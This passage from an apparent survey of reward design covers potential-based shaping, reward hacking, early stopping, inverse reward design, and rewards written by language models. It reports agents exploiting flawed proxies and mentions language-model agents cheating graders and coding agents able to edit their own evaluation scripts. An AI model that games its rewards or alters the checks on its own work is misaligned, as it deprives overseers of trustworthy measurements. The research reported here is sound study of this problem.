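The low figure for the shortest-path potential on the wall task comes mainly from three runs that never learned and moved in loops. The corridor shows one possible cause. Without discounting, a round trip between cells 0 and 1 earns 1.03 − 0.96 = 0.07, so repeated trips slowly accumulate reward. An agent that has never reached the goal may find that pacing back and forth earns steady reward and have no evidence that anything else is better.

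Adding a constant to every non-terminal potential reverses this effect without changing which policy is best. If the designer adds 10 in the corridor, the agent loses 0.13 points on each round trip. However, shaping then subtracts 9 points on the final step, so the agent receives a visible reward of only 1 for reaching the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried a similar shift, but two of ten runs still failed to learn, so the cause of the loops remains unknown.

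The shortest-path potential also relied on information the agent lacked, since a program computed it from a full map that included the position of the gap. This is acceptable in a simulator because the finished policy no longer needs the potential. On an unmapped site, the designer may have only the straight-line distance.

Even a perfect potential preserves any flaws in the original reward. *medR* (2026), a paper on medical treatment, argues that when a reward is based only on whether patients die, preserving its optimal policy helps only if the reward already describes ideal care. The paper therefore makes potentials that track patients' health part of the reward design itself.

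### When shaping reduces the practice needed

In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) asked how much good intermediate rewards can reduce the practice an agent needs. A general exploration method may have to visit every state, since any of them could hold a large reward. In a maze where the agent starts in the middle and the goal is on the right, intermediate rewards that rule out the left half cut the search roughly in half.

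Their algorithm receives a rough estimate Ṽ of the best return from each state. The best return may exceed this estimate, but is never more than β × Ṽ. If Ṽ is 1 and β is 2, for example, the state can return at most 2, so an agent that knows of a route worth 5 need not explore that state. The algorithm also gives smaller exploration bonuses to states with low estimates.

Gupta and colleagues prove that the total reward lost during learning then depends mainly on the number of states that the hint cannot rule out, plus a term that grows much more slowly with practice. A rough hint can therefore help a great deal if it is roughly right everywhere, but if β is large, the ceilings are too high to rule out many states. The proof covers an algorithm that uses the hint to set bonuses and ceilings, not an agent that simply receives F on top of its reward.

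Gupta and colleagues also observe that practitioners rarely use the potential-based form and mostly write bonuses that could change the task. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a 2026 paper on training language-model agents to use websites, argues that the exact method is rarely practical because nobody knows the true potentials. But the theorem holds for any potential, so a bad guess can slow learning but won't change the task.

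### Potentials that change during training

Since a good potential approximates the best achievable return, an agent could use its own estimates of that return as the potential and improve them as it learns. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) does this. According to Khabibullaev and Dandekar, the method helped in some environments and made learning worse in others. Early estimates are often wrong, and the shaping then rewards the agent for acting on its own errors.

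Other methods get the potential from outside the agent. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), a model that handles both images and text helps build a potential that improves throughout training. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) derives the potential from a reward machine and assigns higher values to stages closer to completion. If the sensors are unreliable, the method averages the potentials over the stages the robot might be in. Suppose the potential is 1 when the robot has the coffee and 0 when it doesn't. If the robot's confidence that it has the coffee rises from 20% to 70%, then with a discount factor of 0.9 it receives an added reward of 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.43.

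A changing potential can keep the guarantee only if the potential the agent receives on entering a state equals the one it gives up on leaving, because otherwise the terms don't cancel. If the robot enters cell 1 at a potential of −3 and the program raises that potential to −2 before the next step, one point fails to cancel, ignoring the discount. The program must therefore use the new value both on entering and on leaving.

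Many algorithms also store old steps and learn from them later. Bahrpeyma explains that updating only one of the two potentials in a stored step invalidates the proof. Updating both restores the potential-based form, but the agent's reward then changes slightly with each revision. Bahrpeyma argues that if the potential depends on the agent's own estimates, as in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, the theorem for changing potentials does not by itself guarantee that the original task's optimal policy stays optimal.

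Devidze adapts the reward to the learner. A teacher who knows the optimal policy watches the agent's current behavior and chooses rewards that will improve its next update, while keeping the reward simple enough for a person to interpret. This suits a teacher who wants to train many agents on a task that is already solved. For unsolved tasks, Devidze has the agent design its own shaping rewards during training, using what it has learned so far and bonuses for exploring.

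## How agents exploit errors in a reward function

Potential-based shaping preserves the original reward's optimal policies, even if that reward is wrong. The true reward would score behaviour exactly as people want, but designers have to use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for it. Most hand-written rewards are therefore wrong somewhere, and an agent that gets better at maximising the proxy may get worse at the task.

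### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under the proxy and lowers it under the true reward. Writing J for expected return, this means that two policies π and π′ exist for which

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and improving it can never make things worse.

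One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot cleans each room completely or not at all, a proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which the owner values more. As a rough rule for this robot, a proxy is unhackable only if the rooms it omits are together worth no more than any single room it includes.

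Randomness makes the condition much harder to meet. Suppose there are only two rooms, a kitchen worth 3 when clean and an attic worth 1. The proxy gives a reward of 3 for a clean kitchen and nothing for the attic.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean neither room | 0 | 0 |
| Clean only the attic | 0 | 1 |
| Clean only the kitchen | 3 | 3 |
| Clean both rooms | 3 | 4 |
| Always clean the attic, and the kitchen 99% of the time | 2.97 | 3.97 |

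Among the first four policies, a higher proxy return never comes with a lower true return, but this no longer holds when the policy in the last row is included. A robot that switches from that policy to cleaning only the kitchen gains 0.03 in proxy return and loses 0.97 in true return.

A proxy reward is unhackable if no change of policy raises the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, a proxy is unhackable over all stochastic policies only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, and small changes to a stochastic policy can shift these frequencies in any direction. So unless one return is constant or both increase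 in the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other.

Considering only policies that have nearly the best proxy return or are nearly deterministic doesn't help, because the pair in the example already meets both restrictions. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the policies are limited to a finite set, such as all deterministic policies, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one straight line.

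Designers rarely have a short list of policies during training, because most learning algorithms adjust action probabilities gradually, but they may have one when they compare finished policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected proxy reward is unhackable over a set of just two policies, a reference policy and the optimal policy for that proxy.

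*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that the definition is too restrictive and should separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the task. Skalse and colleagues also think it may be too strict. The definition counts a dishwashing robot's reward as hackable because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, although no robot would find that policy while learning to wash dishes. The theorem therefore rules out a blanket guarantee for imperfect proxies, but it doesn't establish how often agents find the harmful changes.

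### Omissions, weights, measurements and loops

A reward can omit something people care about. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents to set social-distancing rules in a simulated epidemic. The proxy reward counted public health and the economic cost of restrictions, but not the political cost. Agents with larger networks imposed strict rules before there were clear signs of infection. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the researchers expected such rules to provoke public unrest.

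Even when a reward function includes every relevant attribute, it can give one the wrong weight, as with the CARLA reward's tiny penalty for a crash. In one of Pan and colleagues' traffic simulations, the proxy reward penalized lane changes too little, and agents with larger neural networks did worse on the true reward.

Sometimes a reward function measures the designer's intended outcome badly. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour, many of them directly from the researchers involved. In one, a developer wanted an agent to explore the game Pokémon Red and rewarded it for every screen that looked sufficiently different from earlier ones. The agent left its starting room, then stayed in the first town beside animated water and flowers, which kept producing new images. The developer fixed this by requiring a larger difference between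 screens. In an older case, a search program had to design a circuit that produced a steady signal, but the test sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds. The winning circuit passed by amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, because the waves were stable for that long.

Finally, an agent can earn the same reward repeatedly if it undoes its progress or the environment resets it. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe training an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, with the game's score as the reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored about 20% more than human players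 on average.

DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based and so changed the optimal policy. The boat circles to collect this reward, just as the corridor robot paces to collect its progress bonus. Dharna and colleagues add that the agent probably wouldn't have circled if the course had no lagoon or the targets were elsewhere, so a designer cannot find such loops by reading the reward function alone.

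They also report that the designers of a StarCraft II benchmark rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some enemies' shields regrow, so the agents stopped killing those enemies and waited to damage their shields again. Subtracting reward for each shield point that regrew would cancel the gain from this cycle, apart from the effect of discounting.

Agents can exploit flaws in the environment even when the reward is correct. In experiments without reward shaping on the same benchmark, agents ran outside the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in player then took over their units and fought well. This let the agents get the reward for the right result without learning to fight, so the designers fixed the boundary.

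### What happened as agents became more capable

In 2022, Pan and colleagues published one of the first systematic experiments on reward hacking. They built nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulations, trained networks of different sizes on each, and scored the results with the true reward. The table shows how the results varied with network size.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was there an abrupt change? |
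|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Charges too little for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Charges too little for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
| Epidemic | Omits political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
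| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk replaces treatment cost | Yes | No |

The clearest abrupt change came on a motorway with a slip road, when the reward measured average speed instead of commute time. Smaller networks learned to merge their car into the traffic, which slowed the other drivers a little. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the slip road. Suppose nine cars can drive at 100 km/h, and letting a tenth merge slows all ten to 80. If the tenth car stays parked, its passengers never get to work, but the average speed is 90 km/h instead of 80.

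An engineer who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen no sign of this strategy. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends and checking that the proxy and the true reward usually rise together are not enough to catch reward hacking. They compared the two rewards over 30 runs of each policy and found hacking even where the correlation was strongly positive.

Increasing other kinds of capability could also lower the true reward. In Riverraid, where the proxy reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. More precise control of the cars left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward. More testing in the epidemic gave the agent better information and had a similar but slight effect.

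They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by measuring how much a policy's actions differed from those of a trusted policy. Every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task, on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

The researchers chose the flaws, so five declines out of nine can't be used to estimate how often real rewards fail. Some of the declines also depend on what they labelled the true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks gave safer treatment but used more insulin, which is a failure only for a patient who cares most about cost. Larger Riverraid agents with a shooting penalty got higher true scores because they survived longer. Greater capability therefore made some flaws much worse and left others harmless. More recent evidence includes language-model agents that cheat their graders.

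### Stopping before the true reward falls

If optimising a proxy too hard causes harm, a designer could stop training early. Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", suggests that there is a point at which to stop. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain geometrically why the true reward often rises and then falls as the agent optimises the proxy.

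Suppose a cleaning robot has 60 minutes of battery. A minute in the kitchen is worth 1 and a minute in the attic is worth 2, but the designer has swapped these weights in the proxy reward used for training. Training starts with the robot doing nothing and always changes its behavior in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, so it adds two minutes in the kitchen for each minute in the attic.

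| Stage | Kitchen | Attic | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 min | 0 min | 0 | 0 |
| Battery limit reached | 40 min | 20 min | 100 | 80 |
| Proxy maximised | 60 min | 0 min | 120 | 60 |

Until the robot reaches its battery limit, it can do more of everything, so both the proxy return and the true return rise. After that, it can raise the proxy return only by spending less time on the attic, which lowers the true return.

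Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture, in which each reward is an arrow. The designer estimates the largest plausible angle θ between the proxy reward and the true reward. Training stops when the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow. That length is the gain per unit of change when no constraint limits that change.

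In the example, the angle is about 37°, and its sine is 0.6. The first stretch is √(40² + 20²) ≈ 44.7 long and gains 100, or 2.24 per unit of distance, so the threshold is 0.6 × 2.24 ≈ 1.34. The second stretch is 28.3 long and gains 20, or 0.71 per unit. This is below the threshold, so the rule stops training at the battery limit.

The rule guarantees that the true reward won't fall if the designer's bound on the angle is correct. If the designer wrongly assumes that the angle is at most 10°, the threshold is only 0.39, and training continues to the bad outcome. Even a correct bound can stop training too early. If the true reward is for the kitchen alone, the angle is 27°, which is within the designer's bound of 37°. The rule still stops training at 40 minutes in the kitchen, although 60 would have been better.

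Karwowski and colleagues tested small artificial environments with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Early stopping prevented every fall, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. They recommend early stopping mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

A designer who can occasionally measure the true reward can use those measurements to decide how strongly a system should optimise the proxy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies cases where one setting controls this strength. It proves that, under broad conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as the setting increases. Under those conditions, a designer who sees a peak can stop there because no higher one lies beyond it.

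### Treating the written reward as evidence

Early stopping leaves the flawed reward unchanged. Inverse reward design is instead a way to infer what the designer probably meant by it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the fact that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind, so it is good evidence of what they want in those situations but weak evidence of what they want in others.

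The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. It represents a reward as a list of weights w, one for each feature, such as each type of terrain. For every candidate w, the robot computes

P(w, given the written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

1. P(w) is how plausible the candidate seemed before the robot saw the written reward.
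2. φ counts the features the robot encounters when it follows the written reward in training, for example the number of grass cells it crosses.
3. w·φ is how good that behaviour would be if w were the true reward.
4. β is how skilled the robot assumes the designer to be. A higher value makes the written reward stronger evidence.
5. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written. A candidate gains support only if the written reward suits it better than the alternatives would.

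In the paper's main example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The training map contains dirt and grass, and the designer never thinks of lava. The test map is 5% lava. The written reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight through.

Inverse reward design leaves the robot unsure whether the missing lava penalty reflects what the designer wants. Suppose lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 start out equally likely. No route in training crosses lava, so the lava weight changes neither w·φ nor Z(w), and the three values remain equally likely after the calculation. But if the written reward made the robot walk around the grass in training, candidates that favour grass become less likely, and the robot ends up fairly sure about grass.

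The robot also has to act on that uncertainty. The three lava weights average 0, so a robot that plans with the average still drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot sample candidate reward functions and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. Here the worst case is a lava weight of −10, so the robot goes around.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same effect in a grid with one tile of unknown reward. When the agent planned with the average estimate of the reward, it valued crossing the tile at 8.0 and going around at 5.2, so it crossed. When it penalised uncertainty, the value of crossing fell to 2.7 and the agent went around. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies similar caution during training by having the agent learn against a set of plausible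 rewards.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also gave the robot two sensors whose readings matched on every training cell. On the test map, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. Since the written reward could have relied on either sensor, the cautious robot went to a target that registered as one on both. In these simple versions, the method reliably avoided both kinds of failure.

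A harder version had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements per cell. The method still steered robots away from lava when the designer's reward used the raw measurements. It did worse when the reward instead used labels from a classifier that marked each cell as dirt, grass or target. The method then had to learn from behaviour that depended on those labels, which are not a weighted sum of the raw measurements. This made it harder to find weights that matched the behaviour and to work out how uncertain those weights were.

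### Studies with designers

In the original experiments, a computer generated the written rewards. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) tested a related method with people. Participants either tuned one reward to work in every environment, usually five, or wrote a separate reward for each. The program combined the separate rewards by treating each as evidence about a single true reward.

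Thirty people did this for a grid world and 60 for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. In new environments, the gap between the true reward earned and the best possible was 69.8% smaller.

Participants saw the path they were supposed to produce, so they did not have to decide what they wanted, which is often the hard part. The time saving was also not statistically significant with three, seven or nine environments. The method worked best when each environment contained some but not all of the relevant features, because participants then had fewer trade-offs to balance at once.

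Two other methods ask the designer questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) replaces one large design task with a series of simpler choices and updates its estimate of the true reward after each. In tests that used only simulated designers, it identified the true reward better than the original method. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot chooses new environments where the designer's answer would most reduce its uncertainty. These tend to be environments where the current reward fails, such as a nearly empty road on which a car crashes.

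Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' institution tried this method in a simplified driving simulator. Their rewards led to fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, than rewards designed on random environments or on those with the most nearby obstacles. The method can reveal only problems that its simulator can produce, so it would never reveal a problem with lava if the simulator had none.

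### What inverse reward design assumes

The calculations take a lot of computation. To predict what behaviour a possible reward would produce, the robot has to solve a planning problem, and it needs many such solutions to estimate Z(w). He and Dragan's method also plans for each candidate reward in each candidate environment, so 100 of each would mean 10,000 planning problems for every question. They leave open how to combine the method efficiently with reinforcement learning, where each solution could require a full training run.

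The true reward must also be close to a weighted sum of the available features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot described terrain only by its colour values, probably no set of weights would capture what people want. Their model of the designer allows for random mistakes but not consistent ones, such as habitually scoring states by how good each moment feels. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid valuable things, such as a pot of gold, so they expect robots to need follow-up questions as well as caution.

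Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward produces the intended behaviour in training. In the CoastRunners boat race, the agent already circled the lagoon during training, so the method would treat the circling as evidence that the designers wanted it. The method can protect against reward errors in situations nobody considered, but someone still has to watch the trained agent and notice when the reward fails in the situations the designers did consider.

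## Reward functions written by language models

Inverse reward design starts from a reward that a person has already written. Language models can now write the reward as program code, and software can run the cycle of training, checking and revising that designers otherwise carry out by hand. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, calls this iterative reward design.

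### One round of the loop

The researchers illustrate the cycle with an actual run, in which a simulated robot arm learns to press a button.

1. The language model reads a description of the task and the environment's source code. The system leaves out the reward function that came with the environment, so the model can't copy it.
2. The model writes eight reward programs. Each adds up several components, such as one for reaching the button and one for pressing it.
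3. The system checks that the programs run. All eight did.
4. It trains a separate policy on each program for a million steps.
5. It measures how often each policy presses the button. The best policy succeeded in 89% of attempts and the worst in 0%.
6. It keeps the best program, reports to the language model how each component's value changed during training, and asks for revised versions. These go back to step 3.

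The useless reward program and the best one both ran without errors, so the system had to train an agent on each to distinguish them. Training is therefore the main use of compute. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* reduces it by giving each version of the program a short trial and training in full only on the last one.

### Eureka against human-written rewards

The button run used Eureka, the method that started most of this work. Earlier systems had the language model fill in a template of ready-made reward terms, but *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) let GPT-4 write the reward code without a template. GPT-4 wrote 16 programs per round, with five rounds per search and five searches per task, which meant training up to 400 policies for one task. In one revision, for a robot hand turning an object, the model changed a constant from 20 to 30, replaced the raw distance between fingertips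 and object with a score that rises as that distance shrinks, and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast.

Eureka was tested on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, against rewards written by the tasks' own designers. It reportedly did better on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, since it matches the 24 tasks on which Eureka reportedly equalled or beat the human reward.

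For nine of the tasks, "normalised" means measured against what the human reward adds to training on the task metric alone:

normalised score = (Eureka − metric alone) / |human − metric alone|

If agents score 2 with the metric alone, 10 with the human reward and 14 with Eureka's, the normalised score is 12/8, or 1.5.

The comparison was unfair in both directions. The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned to suit the human rewards, but Eureka picked its winner from hundreds of candidates using the same metric that decided the comparison. Its first-round programs did worse than the human ones. So the evidence supports the claim that a language model can find good rewards through a search that uses a lot of computing, but not that it can write them without that search.

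Eureka also improved every human reward that Ma and colleagues gave it as a starting point, including poor ones. Ma and colleagues suspect that people know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them. This fits the Hungry Thirsty study, in which participants assigned a sensible-looking reward to each state and got an agent that never ate.

### Six methods under the same conditions

Dozens of variations followed. *MLREF* (2026), for example, builds rewards from a pool of reusable components and reports gains of 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation over earlier methods. Such figures are hard to compare across papers because each paper uses its own language model, tasks and training set-up.

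*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* removes most of these differences. Its benchmark, BIRD, expresses 14 published methods as settings of one program, and the researchers compared six of them:

- Eureka revises only the best program from each round.
- REvolve keeps several separate populations of programs and combines good ones within each.
- *RF-Agent* (2026) searches a tree of programs, so it can go back to an earlier branch.
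- R\* swaps components between programs and tunes their numbers.
- CARD writes one program per round and can reject it before training if it ranks stored failures above stored successes.
- RDA, short for Reward Design Agent, has a vision model judge the trained policies.

The 21 simulated robot tasks came from four suites: MuJoCo (mostly simple moving bodies), Meta-World (a robot arm), Assistax (physical care for a patient) and HumanoidBench. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and every method except CARD trained 40 policies per search.

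REvolve did best on every suite except HumanoidBench, where RDA did best. CARD did worse than the other methods, but by less than one might expect given that it used about a tenth as much training. None of the remaining methods consistently beat another.

The researchers then took 30 design choices, some from published methods and some their own, and switched each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

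- keeping the policy from the point in training where it earned most under its own reward, instead of the final policy;
- giving the language model a summary of the results;
- choosing between programs by task success;
- showing the language model the last four turns of the search.

Showing the model the environment's source code had no clear benefit, and neither did advice on reward engineering or separate feedback on each component. The result for component feedback is surprising, because Eureka's average score on nine tasks fell by 28.6% when Ma and colleagues removed it. The two experiments used different language models and tasks, so they may both be right. The list of four may not be exact, because with 30 comparisons there is a fair chance that one choice looks helpful by luck.

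Extra rounds brought smaller and smaller improvements. The researchers think this is because most of the programs are weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. The rewards also didn't converge on the human-written ones. On Meta-World they became slightly less similar to them over five rounds, and a reward's similarity to the human version had almost no relation to how well it trained agents.

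To see whether simple choices were enough, the researchers started from RDA and tried 24 variants on four Meta-World tasks. The result, ERA-U, adds five things to RDA:

- The language model explains its design before writing the code.
- The system keeps each policy's best checkpoint, as above.
- The vision model gives a continuous score, and gives it twice.
- The vision model sees data on the robot's state as well as images.
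- A new program replaces the current one only if it beats it.

ERA-S is the same recipe as ERA-U, except that it ranks programs by the environment's own reward or success test instead of the vision model's rating. On average over the 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second, though ERA-U's lead over REvolve was not clear. The order stayed the same when the researchers left out every task they had used during development. On seven of the 21 tasks, however, one of the older methods did best. The researchers expect that further search will easily find better recipes than these two.

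### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Two of the researchers also watched 257 clips of trained policies and rated whether the robot had done the task and whether it had done it naturally. On HumanoidBench, where a humanoid has to walk or crawl, nine of 67 learned policies passed 75% of the reference reward, which is defined by the reward function that comes with the environment. The raters judged all nine unnatural, with the robots flailing their way forward.

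The learning algorithm might have caused the strange learned policies, so the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hops along facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the learned policies, so the human-written reference reward is at least partly at fault.

In Assistax, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons. That force is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

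The study had only two raters, and both knew its purpose, although they didn't know which method had produced each clip. They agreed well about whether a task was done (a rank correlation of 0.83) and less well about naturalness (0.54). The study is too small to estimate how often these methods produce unnatural behaviour, but the hopping policy and the 3-kilonewton force don't depend on subjective ratings.

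The problem also varies by task. Raters' judgments of task success tracked the benchmark score closely on Meta-World (0.78), where success is easy to define for tasks such as pressing a button, but only weakly on HumanoidBench (0.26).

### What people still supply

People still provide the simulator, the task description and, in most methods, the scoring signal. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) argues that Eureka can refine a reward but cannot define good performance. In much of the BIRD comparison, the scoring signal was a complete human-written reward function. The language model never saw that function's code, but the search kept the programs whose trained policies scored well on it, so errors in the function affected which programs were kept.

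Even when a language model writes the reward, people may supply other inputs, and these can be wrong too. The BIRD researchers found mistakes in some of their task descriptions. Park and colleagues found that Eureka's reward for the four-legged robot Anymal slightly beat the human one (0.986 against 0.973), but people had already designed the observations, actions, resets and stopping rules.

Coding agents are taking over some of this work. In RoboCoach, an agent revises the training code as well as the reward. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), RoboCoach's policies succeeded in 68% of trials on four real-robot tasks, compared with 51% for reference policies prepared on a similar budget. The paper also warns that an agent that can edit the evaluation script can change the measurement used to judge its own edits. A set of labelled examples that the agent cannot alter would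 help. However, according to *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), ENPIRE, whose agents write their own success checks for real robots, uses such a set for only one task.

### When a vision model replaces the score

Some goals, such as making a humanoid run well, have no obvious score. For this case, Ma and colleagues had a person describe the faults in words after each round. Most of the 20 people who later compared videos preferred the resulting gait to that of the original Eureka agent, even though it was a bit slower. The drawback of this method is that a person has to watch every round.

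A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can watch how the trained agent behaves. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), which introduces RDA, includes a task in which a humanoid must walk up to a package and push it to a target. The humanoid trained with Eureka's reward threw the package, which counts as a success if the score checks only where the package ends up.

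In RDA, the vision model splits the instruction into subtasks and scores videos of the trained policy on each. In one round, the robot pushed the package by leaning its torso on it. The vision model detected that the hands were barely touching it, and the revised program multiplied the reward for moving the package by the smaller of the two hands' contact values. If the left hand's contact is 0.8 and the right hand's is 0, multiplying by the average, 0.4, would still reward the push. The smaller value is 0, so the robot gets no reward for moving the package until both hands are on it.

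On four HumanoidBench tasks, RDA's policies scored 0.70 for following the instruction, compared with 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for human-written rewards. RDA completed slightly fewer tasks than Eureka. GPT-4.1 assigned the instruction scores. Like the GPT-5 judge that guided the search, it is a vision-language model, so the two may make some of the same mistakes. Human raters in the BIRD study, who looked at different HumanoidBench tasks, didn't find RDA's policies natural.

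Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, trained drivers to win races in a video game while showing good sportsmanship, a goal that is even harder to score. Their vision model compared the trained drivers in pairs. It agreed with human experts 74% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% of the time. The model's agreement was 63% with video alone and 71% with only the recorded data on the cars, so it evidently relied mostly on the data.

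A person still commented on the best driver after each round. With those comments, all ten repeats of the search produced drivers that stayed within limits on collisions and time off the track, and three beat GT Sophy, a superhuman agent with an expert-designed reward. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three of the ten repeats produced drivers that stayed within the limits.

BIRD's results suggest that the vision model also has trouble rating good policies. For poor policies, its ratings were about as close to the benchmark score as the human raters' were. For high-scoring policies, its average error was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.23 for the humans. Some of that error may lie in the benchmark rather than in the model's ratings. Still, if the model can't tell a good policy from a very good one, its ratings give the search little guidance in later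 rounds.

### Vision models as the reward itself

In these systems, the vision model only helps to choose between reward programs. A vision model can also provide the reward directly, which is useful for real robots because a reward program can't read their objects' positions from a simulator. The vision model's mistakes then become part of the reward that the policy learns to maximize. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot learning an assembly task received increasing predicted reward without ever completing the task, because the vision model repeatedly detected successes that hadn't happened.

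In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 robot recordings and found none that scored well across all tasks. In their simulations, more accurate reward models trained better policies (a correlation of 0.83). They also trained their own reward models. Because most robot recordings show successes, they created examples of failure by pairing successful videos with instructions the videos didn't satisfy, the reverse of hindsight replay. On real robots, their larger model trained better policies than Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 did, but rewards provided by humans still worked best.

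Average accuracy can hide a specific error. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a reward model called Robometer to train a simulated arm to open the middle one of several drawers. The arm's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own completion signal raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer errors about the same.

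Robometer had looked accurate beforehand because it scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time. But most of the failures were attempts that made no progress. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalises a policy for moving far from where it started:

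new probability of an outcome ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. The arm began with about 17% successes, 14% wrong drawers and 69% other failures. If the scores double the weight of the first two outcomes relative to the third, the weights become 34, 28 and 69, or 26% successes, 21% wrong drawers and 53% other failures. Both high-scoring outcomes become more common, and the low-scoring one becomes less common.

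Designers can check this before training, using only the starting policy's attempts. Luo and colleagues did so for a block-stacking task and correctly predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong. In that arrangement, the share of attempts that stacked the wrong block rose from 20% to 69%.

One remedy is to redraw each video with every object the instruction doesn't mention back where it started, and score the redrawn version. An arm that opens the wrong drawer then appears to have done nothing. With this change, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer errors rose by only 1.9. On a physical robot, policies trained on the original Robometer reward opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.8% for policies trained on rewards from the redrawn videos.

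## Rules, simulators and learned world models

A reward function scores outcomes, but the agent still has to find out which actions lead to them. A world model supplies that knowledge, and designers can provide one in several forms. If they know the exact rules, they can give them to the agent, which can then search ahead before it moves. A physics simulator is only approximate, but it lets the agent practice without real-world trials. Designers who have neither can collect data and let the agent learn a model from it.

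### Exact rules in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), starting from random play and without studying any human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, list everything they did build into it:

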